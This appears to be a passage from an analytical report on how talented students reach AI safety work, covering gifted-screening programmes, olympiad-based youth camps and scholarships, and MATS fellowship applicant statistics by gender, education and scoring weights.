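The Florida district combined universal testing with a lower threshold for disadvantaged children, and the lower threshold mattered a great deal. Among disadvantaged children classed as gifted, 20 percent of those found by screening and 25 percent of the rest had an IQ of at least 130. If everyone had needed 130, roughly 1 percent of disadvantaged children would have entered the programme after screening, up from perhaps 0.35 percent before, compared with about 6 percent of other children. Screening would have nearly tripled the number of disadvantaged children in the programme, but their chance of entering would still have been about a sixth of other children's. Large differences in measured ability, whatever their source, already existed by age eight, and better screening could not remove them.

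Parents and teachers still influenced the last step, because the district considered their views before placing a child. After screening, 6.4 percent of the group with the lower threshold had a qualifying IQ, but only 4.3 percent entered the programme, about two thirds of those eligible. Among other children, 86 percent of those eligible entered. The comparison is approximate because some children changed groups between the IQ test and third grade.

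In Brazil, the remaining inequality appears at the second paper. Since each school sends about 5 percent of its entrants, the bottom quarter of public schools should supply close to a quarter of the qualifiers. It supplied only 10 percent of Moreira's classrooms near the honourable mention cutoff, about 0.4 times its share of schools. Those schools may be smaller than average, in which case the true ratio is higher. Some of the drop is probably also due to absence, because IMPA does not pay for travel or food, and Iede counts attendance above 65 percent as high. But even the students who attend have had very different schooling before they face the written problems.

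To encourage mathematics teachers to help, IMPA awards them up to 969 prizes, based on the average points their qualifiers earn. A gold medal earns 10 points, and just taking the second paper earns 1. Preparation still depends on which teachers a school has. When Iede's researchers visited schools with strong mathematics results and no entrance exam, they found little organized support from education departments. These results seemed to come largely from individual teachers who had taken on the OBMEP work themselves.

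## Scholarships, camps and books that bring olympiad students to AI safety

OBMEP and the Florida district used public money to search whole populations. Programmes that introduce teenagers to AI safety are much smaller, and several look for students who already have contest medals or very high exam scores. Most charge little or nothing, and some pay for travel. Students still have to hear of them, apply in English and do well on unfamiliar problems.

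Most of these programmes grew out of two overlapping communities. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members consider advanced AI one of the most serious threats to humanity. The rationality community, which gathers on the website LessWrong, studies how people can reason better and has discussed the dangers of AI since it began.

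### The Atlas Fellowship

Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and a colleague founded the Atlas Fellowship in 2022. Their LessWrong announcement, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, offered about 100 students a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme. The money came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, and the Future Fund, which belonged to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Each had given $5 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site.

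FTX went bankrupt that November, which probably explains why the scholarship shrank to $10,000 in 2023. By then Atlas named only Open Philanthropy as its funder. Open Philanthropy granted another $1.8 million from a budget for growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks.

Sources differ on the size of the first Atlas Fellowship class. The organization's own website, which carries its *November 2023 Update* (2023), lists 111 fellows from 18 countries in 2022. Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, a summary of its tax filings, gives 106 students at five programmes, four in Berkeley and one in the United Kingdom. Lumiere Education, a company that sells research programmes to teenagers, reports 128 fellows out of more than 7,000 applicants. Atlas's own count of 111 is the best figure. The 128 may include students who won a scholarship but did not attend, and the number of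 applicants is less certain because it comes from Lumiere alone.

According to the tax filing, the 2022 programmes cost $2.9 million, or about $27,000 per student. That total cannot include every student's full scholarship, since 106 awards of $50,000 would have cost $5.3 million.

Atlas applicants in 2023 filled in a preliminary form in 30 to 60 minutes, spent two to five hours on written answers and, if they got that far, had one or more video interviews. Atlas listed olympiad medals, original research and an SAT score of at least 1500 among its signs of intellectual ability. But it also encouraged students without such records to try the problems, because anyone who could solve them would do well.

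In one question on the website, Aisha studies Brett's genes, Brett studies Carmen's and Carmen studies Darius's. Brett has a certain gene, Aisha and Darius lack it, and Carmen's case is unknown. The task is to say whether anyone with the gene studies someone without it. The answer is yes, because if Carmen has the gene, she is studying Darius, who lacks it, and if she lacks it, Brett is studying her. Solving this takes no advanced mathematics, so the question favours students with contest training far less than Mathcamp's proofs do. However, readers of books on reasoning may recognize it as a variant of a well-known puzzle about married and unmarried people.

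Whether students heard of Atlas depended more on connections. Atlas Fellowship (2022) wrote messages for friends and partners to pass on, and advertised on Twitter, Instagram, LinkedIn and Facebook. It also paid $500 to anyone who nominated a student who had not already applied and who went on to become a fellow. The prize encouraged people to nominate promising teenagers they already knew.

The Perse School, which is a fee-paying school in Cambridge, England, had four pupils selected in the first year. According to *Atlas Fellowship*, the school's report, three of them had heard about the programme from the assistant director of studies. The fourth heard about it from a languages teacher after taking part in the UK Linguistics Olympiad. If all four attended, the school supplied nearly 4 percent of the class. One school's result may be due to chance, and its pupils had to pass the same stages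 as everyone else. Still, pupils at a school that already had many other advantages learned about Atlas from staff, much as students learn about the AMC from a math mentor.

Atlas paid for flights, visas, food and housing, but it could not guarantee a visa. It planned to announce its 2023 fellows on June 10, for sessions in California that began on July 15 and August 8. Five to eight weeks is very little time to get an American visa, so students who did not need one had an advantage.

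In November 2023, Vollmer announced that Atlas would run no more programmes. He had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year, but funders now seemed unlikely to support that. The programmes had also achieved less than he had hoped. As AI advanced, he and other staff thought they would do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

Fellows from 2022 rated their satisfaction at 9 out of 10, both at the end of the programme and several months later. The typical fellow also reported using techniques for better reasoning about once a week, up from once a month. These ratings come from people who had just received a large scholarship, and there was no comparison group. Vollmer's admission that the results fell short is more informative, since he had good reason to present the programme favourably. Neither the ratings nor his letter shows how many fellows went on to work in AI safety.

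### SPARC, ESPR and PAIR

SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, is an American camp for teenagers who are good at mathematics. Its European counterpart began as EuroSPARC and is now called the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR). ESPR's past participants include IMO gold medallists, web entrepreneurs and student researchers, and Open Philanthropy had given the camp $510,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *European Summer Program on Rationality*. A team called FABRIC runs ESPR and a second camp, the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR).

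In 2026 both camps ran for 11 days in Somerset, in the west of England. ESPR accepted students aged 16 to 19 and taught subjects such as game theory, cryptography, logic, AI and cognitive science. PAIR accepted students aged 16 to 21 and covered how AI systems work, mathematical theories of the human mind and the links between them. FABRIC described both as workshops for mathematically talented students.

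Teaching, food and lodging were free, and students could apply for help with travel. Families knew before applying that they would owe no fees, unlike families applying to the Ross Program.

The deadline for both camps was January 12, six weeks before the earliest deadline among the American mathematics camps, so students had to hear of the two camps by the winter holidays. FABRIC advertised on LessWrong, which helped teenagers who already read the site or had a friend who did. The camps' appeal to mathematical talent may also put off students who would do well but have never entered a contest. PAIR is more open to late starters, because its age limit of 21 admits students who discover these subjects at university, when they are too old for the IMO.

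The camps advertise their medallists but not the share of girls, the countries represented or the kinds of school participants attended. If they took only IMO contestants, they would be choosing from a group that is about one-ninth girls. They also accept students with other backgrounds and may try to balance their intake, so their share of girls could be much higher.

### Leaf and Non-Trivial

Online programmes require no travel or visas. Leaf offers courses to students aged 15 to 19, including one on the dangers of AI and others on ethics, biology and policy. The summer 2026 courses took a few hours a week, so students could fit them around a job or family duties. Fees depend on what a family can afford and can be zero. Students attend live seminars with mentors from Oxford, Cambridge and leading American universities, so they need good English and a reliable internet connection.

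Leaf is easier to take part in than a residential camp, but it also presents itself as selective. Its 2026 flyer quotes four students, three of whom had qualified for the AIME or the USAJMO and one of whom had won gold in a Brazilian science olympiad. Advertisers choose impressive examples, so these four are weak evidence about the average participant. A teenager who has never entered a contest might still conclude that the courses are not meant for them.

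Parkstone Grammar School, a selective state school for girls in the south of England, put the flyer on its website. Schools like this help Leaf reach able girls who do not compete in olympiads. But Parkstone's pupils have already passed an entrance exam, and few schools pass on such notices to everyone who might benefit.

Leaf also directs its students to Non-Trivial, a selective online fellowship for teenagers, as a next step. How many students reach Non-Trivial matters more than how many enrol in Leaf's courses. In Agarwal and Gaule's trial, most olympiad students given a free place on an online course did not finish it. Leaf's courses are shorter and include more discussion, which may help more students finish.

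### The proposal to give books to IMO and EGMO contestants

In early 2019, Mikhail Yagudin applied for $28,000 to give contestants at the EGMO and the IMO printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The novel, by the early AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about 2,000 pages long and free online. In it, Harry Potter applies scientific reasoning to magic, and it has introduced many readers to the rationality community. Yagudin budgeted for about 200 copies at EGMO 2019 in Kyiv and 450 at IMO 2020 in St Petersburg, at up to $43 each.

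Yagudin applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund's managers recommended the grant, but the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had the final say, did not approve it (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019). At least one later critic assumed that the money had been spent. The plan for the IMO would have been difficult to carry out anyway, because the 2020 contest took place online (Samuel Beatty Fund, *Samuel Beatty EGMO/IMO Reports*).

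The manager who recommended the grant had three main reasons for choosing mathematics contestants. He believed olympiads select strongly for intelligence and, to a lesser extent, for conscientiousness and creativity. He also thought contestants were young enough that a book could still influence their choice of university or career. Finally, those who liked the book could go on to SPARC or ESPR, which already worked with such students. He had visited SPARC events and been impressed by the participants' altruism and ambition. He considered mathematical skill more relevant to AI safety than the skills that other contests reward. He said the weakest part of the case was his lack of knowledge about the applicant's team.

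One critic argued that there was no evidence that this was among the best uses of $28,000. The critic said that shorter, cheaper books and free talks could also interest students in effective altruism, and that if the aim was better reasoning, olympiad contestants needed it less than almost anyone. Other critics worried about the fund's reputation, or thought that four heavy volumes would put readers off and that a booklet of the opening chapters would work better.

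Supporters replied that the novel teaches students to think clearly about the future of the world, which is a different skill from solving contest problems. They wanted students to think better, whether or not those students joined a movement. The contest organizers had read the novel and liked it, so they were willing to hand it out as a prize. Yagudin doubted that they would accept a book about effective altruism. As for the length, the manager had lent his own printed copy to at least five people and thought that perhaps one of them would have read the book from a link.

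The critics were right that the case rested on impressions. The manager's view of olympiad students came partly from SPARC, whose participants had chosen to spend a summer on rationality and were probably more interested in it than the average contestant. But the whole proposal would have cost only about as much as hosting one student at Atlas in 2022. The books would have been the better investment if they changed the plans of more than one recipient in 650 as much as Atlas changed those of an average fellow. Nobody has measured either effect. An organizer could have tested the books by giving them to half of the national teams, chosen at random, and asking all the contestants about their plans a few years later.

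As a way of reaching people, the gift would have removed almost every remaining barrier. Contestants would not have had to hear of anything, apply or pay. They would have needed only to be on a national team, which is the hardest stage of all. Prestin (2019), in *Bericht über die 60. Internationale Mathematik-Olympiade (IMO)*, counted 65 girls and 556 boys from 112 countries at that year's contest, so girls were 10.5 percent of contestants. The EGMO would have changed this considerably. With 200 sets for girls there and 450 for IMO contestants, about 38 percent of the books would have gone to girls:

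(200 + 0.105 × 450) ÷ 650 ≈ 0.38

### Books for Russian olympiad winners

A separate project has been sending the same novel to Russian olympiad winners since December 2022, without money from effective altruism's funders. Its organizer had raised money from the public to print 21,000 copies and still had thousands left. *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian* (HPMOR is the novel's usual abbreviation) describes the organizer's plan. Talented students would read the novel, share it with friends and adopt some of its values, and emails would then introduce them to effective altruism and to particular causes. By August 2024, 1,400 copies had gone to winners of contests in mathematics, computer science and other sciences. Postage within Russia cost $5 to $10 per copy.

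The organizer's evidence was that most Russian members of the effective altruism movement had come to it through the novel. This shows that the novel can lead readers to the movement, but not how often it does, because the count leaves out readers who never got involved. Two IMO medallists who commented on the project disagreed about it. One had come to AI safety partly because of the novel, while the other saw no value in giving it to potential researchers.

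According to *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, the organizer had contact details for 1,500 recipients of the books, including more than 60 medallists from the IMO and the International Olympiad in Informatics, but no time to follow up. The only follow-up had been an email about the Atlas Fellowship to some recipients who were still at school, and a couple of them became fellows.

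In *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR?* (2026), the organizer reported that over half of the people who rated the books gave them 10 out of 10. However, the winners had asked for the books, some after already reading the novel, and those who enjoyed it were probably more likely to send in a rating. A high rating also doesn't show that a reader became interested in AI safety.

A later offer is better evidence of that interest. The organizer emailed 1,700 winners who had received the novel and offered them a Russian edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. Within a few days, 173 printed and 43 electronic copies had gone out. If each went to a different person, about one in eight had accepted. That is a good response to an email, although accepting a free book takes far less commitment than choosing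 a career.

Students don't have to buy the book or read English, but which students the project reaches depends on how Russia finds its olympiad winners. Chernenko and Romanenko studied winners of the national school olympiad and found that schools, teachers, relatives and other contestants all help students learn what olympiads can offer, but that access to this information and support is unequal. One commenter on the book project, whose knowledge was about 35 years old, suggested adding students from the Tournament of Towns, a mathematics contest that may be easier to enter from remote places. The organizer replied that the national olympiad pays for qualifiers' travel, but paid travel to the final doesn't help students who never entered the regional round.

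### Searching where contests have already sorted

The table compares the barriers that each route removes with those that remain.

| Route | Removes | Leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | Fees, travel costs, visa fees | Hearing of it, English, a long application, getting a visa |
| ESPR and PAIR | Fees, lodging, some travel costs | Hearing of them by January, English, mathematical preparation |
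| Leaf | Travel, and fees for families who cannot pay | Hearing of it, English, internet access, finishing the course |
| Books at the IMO and EGMO (proposed) | Cost, hearing of the offer, applying | Getting onto a national team, probably English |
| Books for Russian winners | Cost, English | Winning an olympiad, hearing of the offer |

The main argument for recruiting from contests is that most of the search for talented students has already been done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme wants students with a talent found in one teenager in 10,000 but in one in five contest finalists. Its application process correctly passes 80 percent of the students who have the talent and wrongly passes 1 percent of those who don't.

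| | All teenagers | Contest finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Students assessed | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable students who pass | 80 | 160 |
| Unsuitable students who pass | 9,999 | 8 |
| Share of those passing who are suitable | 0.8% | 95% |

The same application is excellent for choosing among finalists but nearly useless for choosing among all teenagers. A programme could add further tests to weed out the 9,999, but a small staff cannot interview them all. Brazil can search widely because schools give and mark the first paper.

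Recruiting from contest lists can also produce a more international group than an open call. Atlas accepted applications from anywhere and had fellows from 18 countries, while the medallists in the first two classes of BIG scholars came from 32. The comparison is rough because BIG is for students from outside Britain and Atlas may have had many Americans. The difference is still plausible, since over 100 countries choose an IMO team, while news of Atlas spread largely through English-speaking networks.

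One argument against recruiting through olympiads is that contests miss able girls at ordinary schools and many students whose schools have no math mentor. Programmes that recruit the students contests do find compete for the same people. A medallist may hear from universities, scholarship funds and trading firms before an AI safety camp contacts them. The camp then adds little to the medallist's opportunities, though it may still change what they work on. For a student without a club or a coach, a camp could do both, but the student might need years of teaching before being ready for research.

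The routes to AI safety also overlap. Some Atlas fellows came from the Russian mailing list, one reason for offering books to olympiad contestants was that SPARC and ESPR existed, and Leaf sends students on to Non-Trivial. Students on one of these lists are likely to hear about several programmes, but those outside the network may not hear about any. Because the programmes share sources, five of them will find far fewer than five times as many people as one would.

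Contest results are also a narrow measure. AI safety needs people who can write, negotiate and run organizations, and even research depends on choosing good problems as well as solving them. Atlas tried to account for this by seeking initiative and curiosity. One of the Perse pupils, who described himself as very focused on mathematics, thought Atlas had chosen him because it wanted students who had pursued their own projects.

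A programme can advertise more widely without lowering its standard. It could send a short set of puzzles like Atlas's, in several languages, to schools that serve poor families, and invite students who do well to complete a longer application. In Tamil Nadu, a sample of the actual work was a much better predictor of who would complete a course than exam scores were. The puzzles would still favour children who had learned to enjoy such problems, but they could also reach children whose schools had not entered them for a contest.

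The choice also depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. Someone who expects the decisive work to happen within a few years may prefer medallists who are almost ready for university, because finding and teaching twelve-year-olds would take too long. But even a seventeen-year-old medallist usually needs several more years before doing independent research. Vollmer and his colleagues went further and left youth programmes to work on AI safety directly.

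## Who enters AI safety research through the MATS fellowship

MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, is a research fellowship that places people with AI safety mentors. A cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Nearly all applicants have been to college, so they are some years older than the teenagers recruited by olympiad scholarships and camps. If those programs shape the field, some of their influence should be visible among MATS applicants and fellows.

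MATS (2026) analysed applications from five cohorts, 6.0 to 10.0, the last of which ran in summer 2026. The analysis is dated May 10 and has no named author. It appears to be an internal review, because it uses MATS's internal applicant files and includes recommendations for the autumn 2026 cohort. Its written summaries contradict its tables in several places, and the tables are safer to rely on.

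### How MATS chose its 2026 fellows

MATS has become much harder to get into. It accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. In 2026 it made offers to 5.7 percent.

Applicants in 2026 first described their background and chose one or more research tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and a language model then scored the remaining applications against rubrics. Those who did well enough applied to streams, each run by one or more mentors, and the streams ranked the people they wanted. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers.

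| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 40% |
| Heard from at least one stream | 519 | 65% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

The largest track, empirical research, attracted 1,683 applicants. Its scoring formula was

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

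Technical execution was 50 percent machine learning engineering, 30 percent software engineering and 20 percent mathematics. It made up 35 percent of the composite, so mathematics counted for 7 percent of the composite (0.35 × 0.20).

MATS also multiplied the research score by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how closely an applicant's experience matched the streams they had chosen. This could hurt a former olympiad medallist with a doctorate in number theory. Suppose every score runs from 0 to 1 and the medallist's research score is 0.8. If MATS classes number theory as distant from the stream's work, that score falls to 0.48, which lowers the composite by 0.16. Raising the mathematics score from 0 to 1 adds only 0.07.

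### Women and men among applicants

Women made up 24 percent of applicants with a recorded gender in cohort 7.0 and 31 percent in cohort 10.0. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* also reports how many applicants passed the mentors' bar, a wider group than those who received an offer. For cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, MATS had to use a substitute for this measure.

| Cohort | Applicants with recorded gender | Women's share | Men who passed | Women who passed |
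|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 517 | 24% | 8.2% (5.9–11.4) | 11.1% (6.7–17.8) |
| 8.0 | 845 | 27% | 7.0% (5.2–9.4) | 5.3% (3.0–9.0) |
| 9.0 | 700 | 29% | 9.3% (7.0–12.2) | 10.2% (6.8–15.2) |
| 10.0 | 1,373 | 31% | 8.3% (6.7–10.2) | 7.0% (4.9–9.8) |

Women passed at a higher rate than men in two cohorts and at a lower rate in the other two, and the intervals overlap each time. Over all four cohorts, 7.8 percent of women and 8.2 percent of men passed. The 95 percent interval for that difference runs from about 2.4 percentage points in men's favour to 1.6 in women's. Women's chances of passing could therefore have been up to 30 percent lower than men's or 20 percent higher, and repeat applicants make the true uncertainty a little larger. Seven of the 70 non-binary applicants passed, but these numbers are too small for a useful comparison.

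Similar pass rates do not prove that MATS treated women and men alike. If women apply only when they are very well qualified, they should pass more often than men, so equal rates would suggest bias against women. MATS does not compare pass rates for women and men with the same scores.

Still, most of the imbalance exists before anyone assesses an application. Women are about half of the population, but in 2026 they were 31 percent of applicants and 28 percent of those who passed. If women had passed at the same rate as men, about 36 would have passed instead of 30, and their share would have been about 32 percent. In the AMC, by contrast, girls enter almost as often as boys and become scarce only at high scores.

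In the recorded data, the rise in women's share is too large to be chance, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 11 percentage points. But MATS recorded the gender of only 62 percent of its 2026 applicants and 54 to 59 percent of those in earlier cohorts. It also took the answers from different forms in different years. If women became more willing to answer the question, their recorded share would rise even if the mix of applicants had not changed. MATS says the share of non-binary applicants also grew, but in its table that share fell from 2.7 to 1.8 percent.

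### Race, country and education

MATS reaches no firm conclusion about race. Most racial groups in a single cohort are small, which makes their pass rates very uncertain, and race is missing for many applicants to cohort 9.0. The MATS demographic comparison does not cover nationality, so it cannot show whether the program draws fellows from the same rich countries that are overrepresented at the IMO.

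The education figures are usable only up to cohort 9.0. The table takes three of the five cohorts from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

| Education level | 6.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No college | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Bachelor's | 44% | 35% | 35% |
| Master's | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| Doctoral | 20% | 28% | 8% |
| Total | 98% | 101% | 75% |

From cohort 6.0 to 9.0, the bachelor's share fell and the doctoral share rose, although MATS writes that the bachelor's share has grown and the doctoral share has shrunk modestly. The doctoral share appears to fall sharply in 10.0, but a quarter of that cohort is missing from the 2026 column. If most of the missing people were at doctoral level, the true doctoral share would be about a third and the earlier rise would have continued. Until someone corrects the column, there is no good reason to believe that MATS applicants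 are becoming less credentialed.

### Mathematics and the mentors' choices

MATS chose the weights in its composite by judgment. It later checked which weights would best have predicted the mentors' choices, using 480 empirical-track applicants who had reached the streams, 65 of whom mentors had ranked. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* fits a logistic regression to estimate how each score changes the odds that a stream ranks an applicant. It then sets any negative weight to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1.

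| Score | Assigned weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Machine learning engineering | 0.175 | 0 |
| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Soft skills | 0.15 | 0.05 |

In the table, the fitted weight for mathematics is more than three times the assigned one. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* nevertheless says in its summary that the mathematics coefficient was smaller than the assigned weights would suggest.

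MATS gives no intervals for the individual weights, and 65 successes are few for estimating five weights. The fitted weights also predict only slightly better overall than the assigned ones. A composite using the fitted weights has a 71 percent chance of placing a randomly chosen ranked applicant above a randomly chosen unranked one, compared with 67 percent for the assigned weights and 50 percent for guessing. The intervals for the two composites overlap widely, and the fitted weights have an advantage because MATS derived them from the same applicants. Mathematics probably did matter more to mentors than MATS had assumed, but 0.23 is a rough estimate.

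The preference also varied between streams. Interpretability streams, which study what happens inside AI models, put great weight on mathematics and research skills, while streams on controlling and overseeing AI systems put more weight on software engineering and soft skills. A strong mathematician's advantage therefore depends on which streams they apply to.

None of this shows that mentors favour olympiad contestants. MATS does not say what evidence the language model used for the mathematics score, and does not mention contest results. A medal on a CV might have raised the score, but so might a mathematics degree or a paper with difficult proofs. Someone with all three would get a high score even without the medal.

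Raising the weight on mathematics from 0.07 to 0.23 would lower women's share of the applicants who reach the streams if the men who apply have higher mathematics scores than the women, perhaps because more of them trained for contests. MATS could check this before changing the formula by recalculating the composite for its 2026 applicants and comparing the results by gender.

### Predicting how fellows perform

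Mentors' rankings measure whom mentors wanted, not who did good work. For earlier cohorts, MATS also has mentors' ratings of their fellows during the programme for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares these ratings with education, a coding test and other application data. From cohort 8.0, the comparison also includes reviewers' scores for such things as research independence and publications.

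These features accounted for 8 percent of the variation in ratings in cohort 7.0, 34 percent in 8.0 and 26 percent in 9.0. MATS summarizes this as less than 25 percent in every cohort, which is wrong for 8.0 and 9.0. But the true predictive power is probably lower than those two figures suggest, because a model with many features and few people will always fit some of the variation by chance. MATS used roughly seven to nine features for 67 fellows in cohort 8.0 and 55 in 9.0. With those numbers, features with no predictive value would typically account for 11 to 17 percent of the variation. After a standard correction, the features account for about a quarter of the variation in 8.0, around an eighth in 9.0 and almost none in 7.0.

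Mentors who rated a fellow highly on one dimension tended to rate them highly on all four, so the ratings mostly capture a single general impression. Mentors may also differ in how generously they rate.

The CodeSignal coding test is the closest thing in the data to a contest. In cohorts 7.0 to 9.0, applicants with higher scores were considerably more likely to get in, but among those who got in, scores were unrelated to mentors' ratings. MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who got in with poor coding scores usually had some other strength, such as an excellent research record, that would raise their ratings. Scores could therefore predict how well applicants in general would do, even if they don't predict ratings among fellows. The same problem would affect a comparison of fellows with and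 without olympiad medals.

When MATS made the analysis, the 2026 cohort had only just begun the programme and had no performance ratings. It is therefore unknown whether the mathematics score, which predicts mentors' choices, also predicts good research.

### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

MATS's published figures start at the application stage, so they don't show how people first came to the field. Open Philanthropy, which funded both SPARC and ESPR, surveyed people about this between September and November 2020. The respondents were doing or considering longtermist work, which is intended to improve humanity's long-term future. This work included AI safety as well as other fields, such as preventing engineered pandemics and running effective altruism groups.

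Participation was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in each field to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable, and 217 of the 242 people invited replied. The high response rate is reassuring, but the choice of whom to invite matters more, because advisers can recommend only people they know, and they are more likely to know those who passed through well-connected universities and organizations.

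Of the respondents, 61 percent had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, which Open Philanthropy identified by averaging two international rankings, and 44 percent had been undergraduates at one. The undergraduate figure is a better guide to where people came from, because some respondents probably chose Oxford for graduate work to join the longtermist research institutes there. In an open 2019 survey of the effective altruism movement, only about 15 percent of respondents had been undergraduates at the same universities. The difference suggests that either the work itself or the advisers' networks selected strongly for elite universities, but the survey cannot distinguish between the two.

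According to Open Philanthropy, the median respondent first came across these ideas at age 20, and 27 percent had come across them by 18. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that 9 percent had by 16. A friend, relative or other personal contact played some part in 36 percent of cases.

Open Philanthropy says of SPARC and ESPR, the camps that recruit through olympiads, only that several respondents had found them helpful and would recommend them to people like themselves, without giving a number. For most of its measures, it published only the ten influences with the highest scores, to avoid embarrassing organizations that scored lower. Eighty Thousand Hours, a careers advice charity, scored consistently well, as did effective altruism groups and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer.

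Other evidence on the camps is anecdotal. *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* cites personal acquaintance with "a decent number" of SPARC and ESPR alumni who had gone on to work on high-priority problems. It also recalls a show of hands at a workshop for people fairly new to longtermism, where about two thirds said they had heard of effective altruism before they were 18. That is far above the survey's 27 percent, but the group was small. One commenter who was more doubtful about recruiting at schools said that data from SPARC could change his mind, but he had not seen any.

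Open Philanthropy reports that respondents thought, on average, that 16 would have been the best age for them to hear of these ideas. Many wished they had known about them before choosing what to study. This gives some support for recruiting at school, but the evidence comes only from people for whom the ideas turned out to matter. Rose acknowledges that the survey captures very little about those who lost interest or never started.

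The survey is also out of date. Rose thinks most of the influences it recorded happened between 2015 and 2018, before the Atlas Fellowship existed and before AI became part of everyday life. A student who applies to MATS today may have learned about the dangers of AI from the news.

### How much olympiad routes could explain

Contests could affect women's share of AI safety researchers only in proportion to the number of researchers they supply. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 10 percent of people who come through olympiad routes are women, close to their share at the IMO, and that 30 percent of people who come by other routes are. If olympiad routes supply a fraction p of all entrants, women's overall share is

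0.10 × p + 0.30 × (1 − p)

The last column of the table shows how far women's share would rise if the olympiad entrants had the same mix as everyone else.

| Entrants from olympiad routes | Women among all entrants | Shortfall from 50% | Part due to olympiad routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 21 points | 1 point |
| 20% | 26% | 24 points | 4 points |
| 50% | 20% | 30 points | 10 points |

Even if half of all entrants came through olympiads, this route would account for only a third of the shortfall of women. If 20 percent did, it would account for a sixth. The rest would come from whatever keeps women at 30 percent of the other entrants.

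The 10 percent figure probably exaggerates the effect, because few programmes recruit only from the IMO. Girls were 23 percent of the olympiad students in Agarwal and Gaule's trial, and women were 39 percent of the first class of BIG scholars. If women made up 23 percent of entrants from the olympiad routes, and a fifth of all entrants came through those routes, women's overall share would be 28.6 percent, only 1.4 points below the 30 percent on the other routes.

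Women's share alone cannot show how large the olympiad routes are. Women were 28 percent of those who passed the mentors' bar in 2026. If they were 30 percent of entrants from other routes, the formula implies that 10 percent of everyone who passed came through olympiads. But the 30 percent is invented, and the result depends on it. If the figure were 35 percent, the olympiad share would be 28 percent, and if it were 40 percent, the olympiad share would also be 40 percent.

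The size of the youth programmes is better evidence. If all 111 of Atlas's 2022 fellows had applied to MATS in 2026, they would have made up 5 percent of applicants. Most of them surely did not apply, though SPARC and ESPR alumni would add to the total. Camp alumni may also be unusually successful applicants. If they were 5 percent of applicants and passed at three times the rate of everyone else, they would be about 14 percent of those who passed. Direct recruitment through youth programmes therefore seems more likely to resemble the first two rows of the table than the third.

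Contests can also have an indirect effect. A medallist may win a place at Cambridge partly because of the medal, join an effective altruism group there at 19 and apply to MATS at 23. In Open Philanthropy's survey, this person would be among the majority who first encountered the ideas after 18. How much the contest contributed to this route depends on whether Cambridge would have admitted the student without it.

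The effect on the number of women also depends on whether places are limited. Suppose a field has 80 entrants, 24 of them women, and a new olympiad programme adds 20 people, two of them women. Women's share falls from 30 to 26 percent, but their number rises from 24 to 26. MATS has about 120 places, so its olympiad entrants partly replace other people. If the 20 newcomers instead replaced 20 people, six of them women, there would be four fewer women than without the programme.

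### Universities, visas and self-selection

University study probably shapes the field more than youth programmes do. In the 2020 survey, university groups received between 65 and 75 percent of the credit that respondents gave to all effective altruism groups. Rose found that four universities, Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, accounted for 40 to 55 percent of that credit. People at other universities had fewer chances to join an active group, whatever their ability.

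An AI safety fellowship that recruits mainly from STEM degrees will have more male applicants even if it never considers contest results. Of the respondents, 68 percent had studied a STEM subject. In most countries men outnumber women in computer science, and Calaway found that even among top AMC scorers, girls choose STEM subjects less often than boys.

Visas are more likely to affect which countries fellows come from than how many are women. Someone may not apply because a visa seems unlikely, or may win a place and be unable to take it up. Measuring either effect at MATS would require the nationalities of applicants, people with offers and those who arrived, and even these data would leave out people who never applied.

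Self-selection must explain part of the gap among MATS applicants, since the fellowship had not yet rejected anyone, but it is not a complete explanation. A woman may not apply because she prefers other work, has not heard of MATS or wrongly thinks she has no chance. Better advertising can correct the last two. Interest also differs among people who already know the ideas well. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* found that the respondents most engaged with effective altruism rated AI risks as an especially high priority. Recruiting through the movement will therefore favour people already deeply involved in it.

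Connections still matter after someone applies. In 2026, applicants could name up to two references, which an AI system sorted into eight types. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that references from AI safety organizations were the best predictor of being ranked, and MATS recommends pointing them out to mentors. Such a reference may reflect real experience in the field, but it is much harder to get for a talented applicant from a university with no AI safety group. Emphasizing these references would add to the advantage of people who joined the network early.

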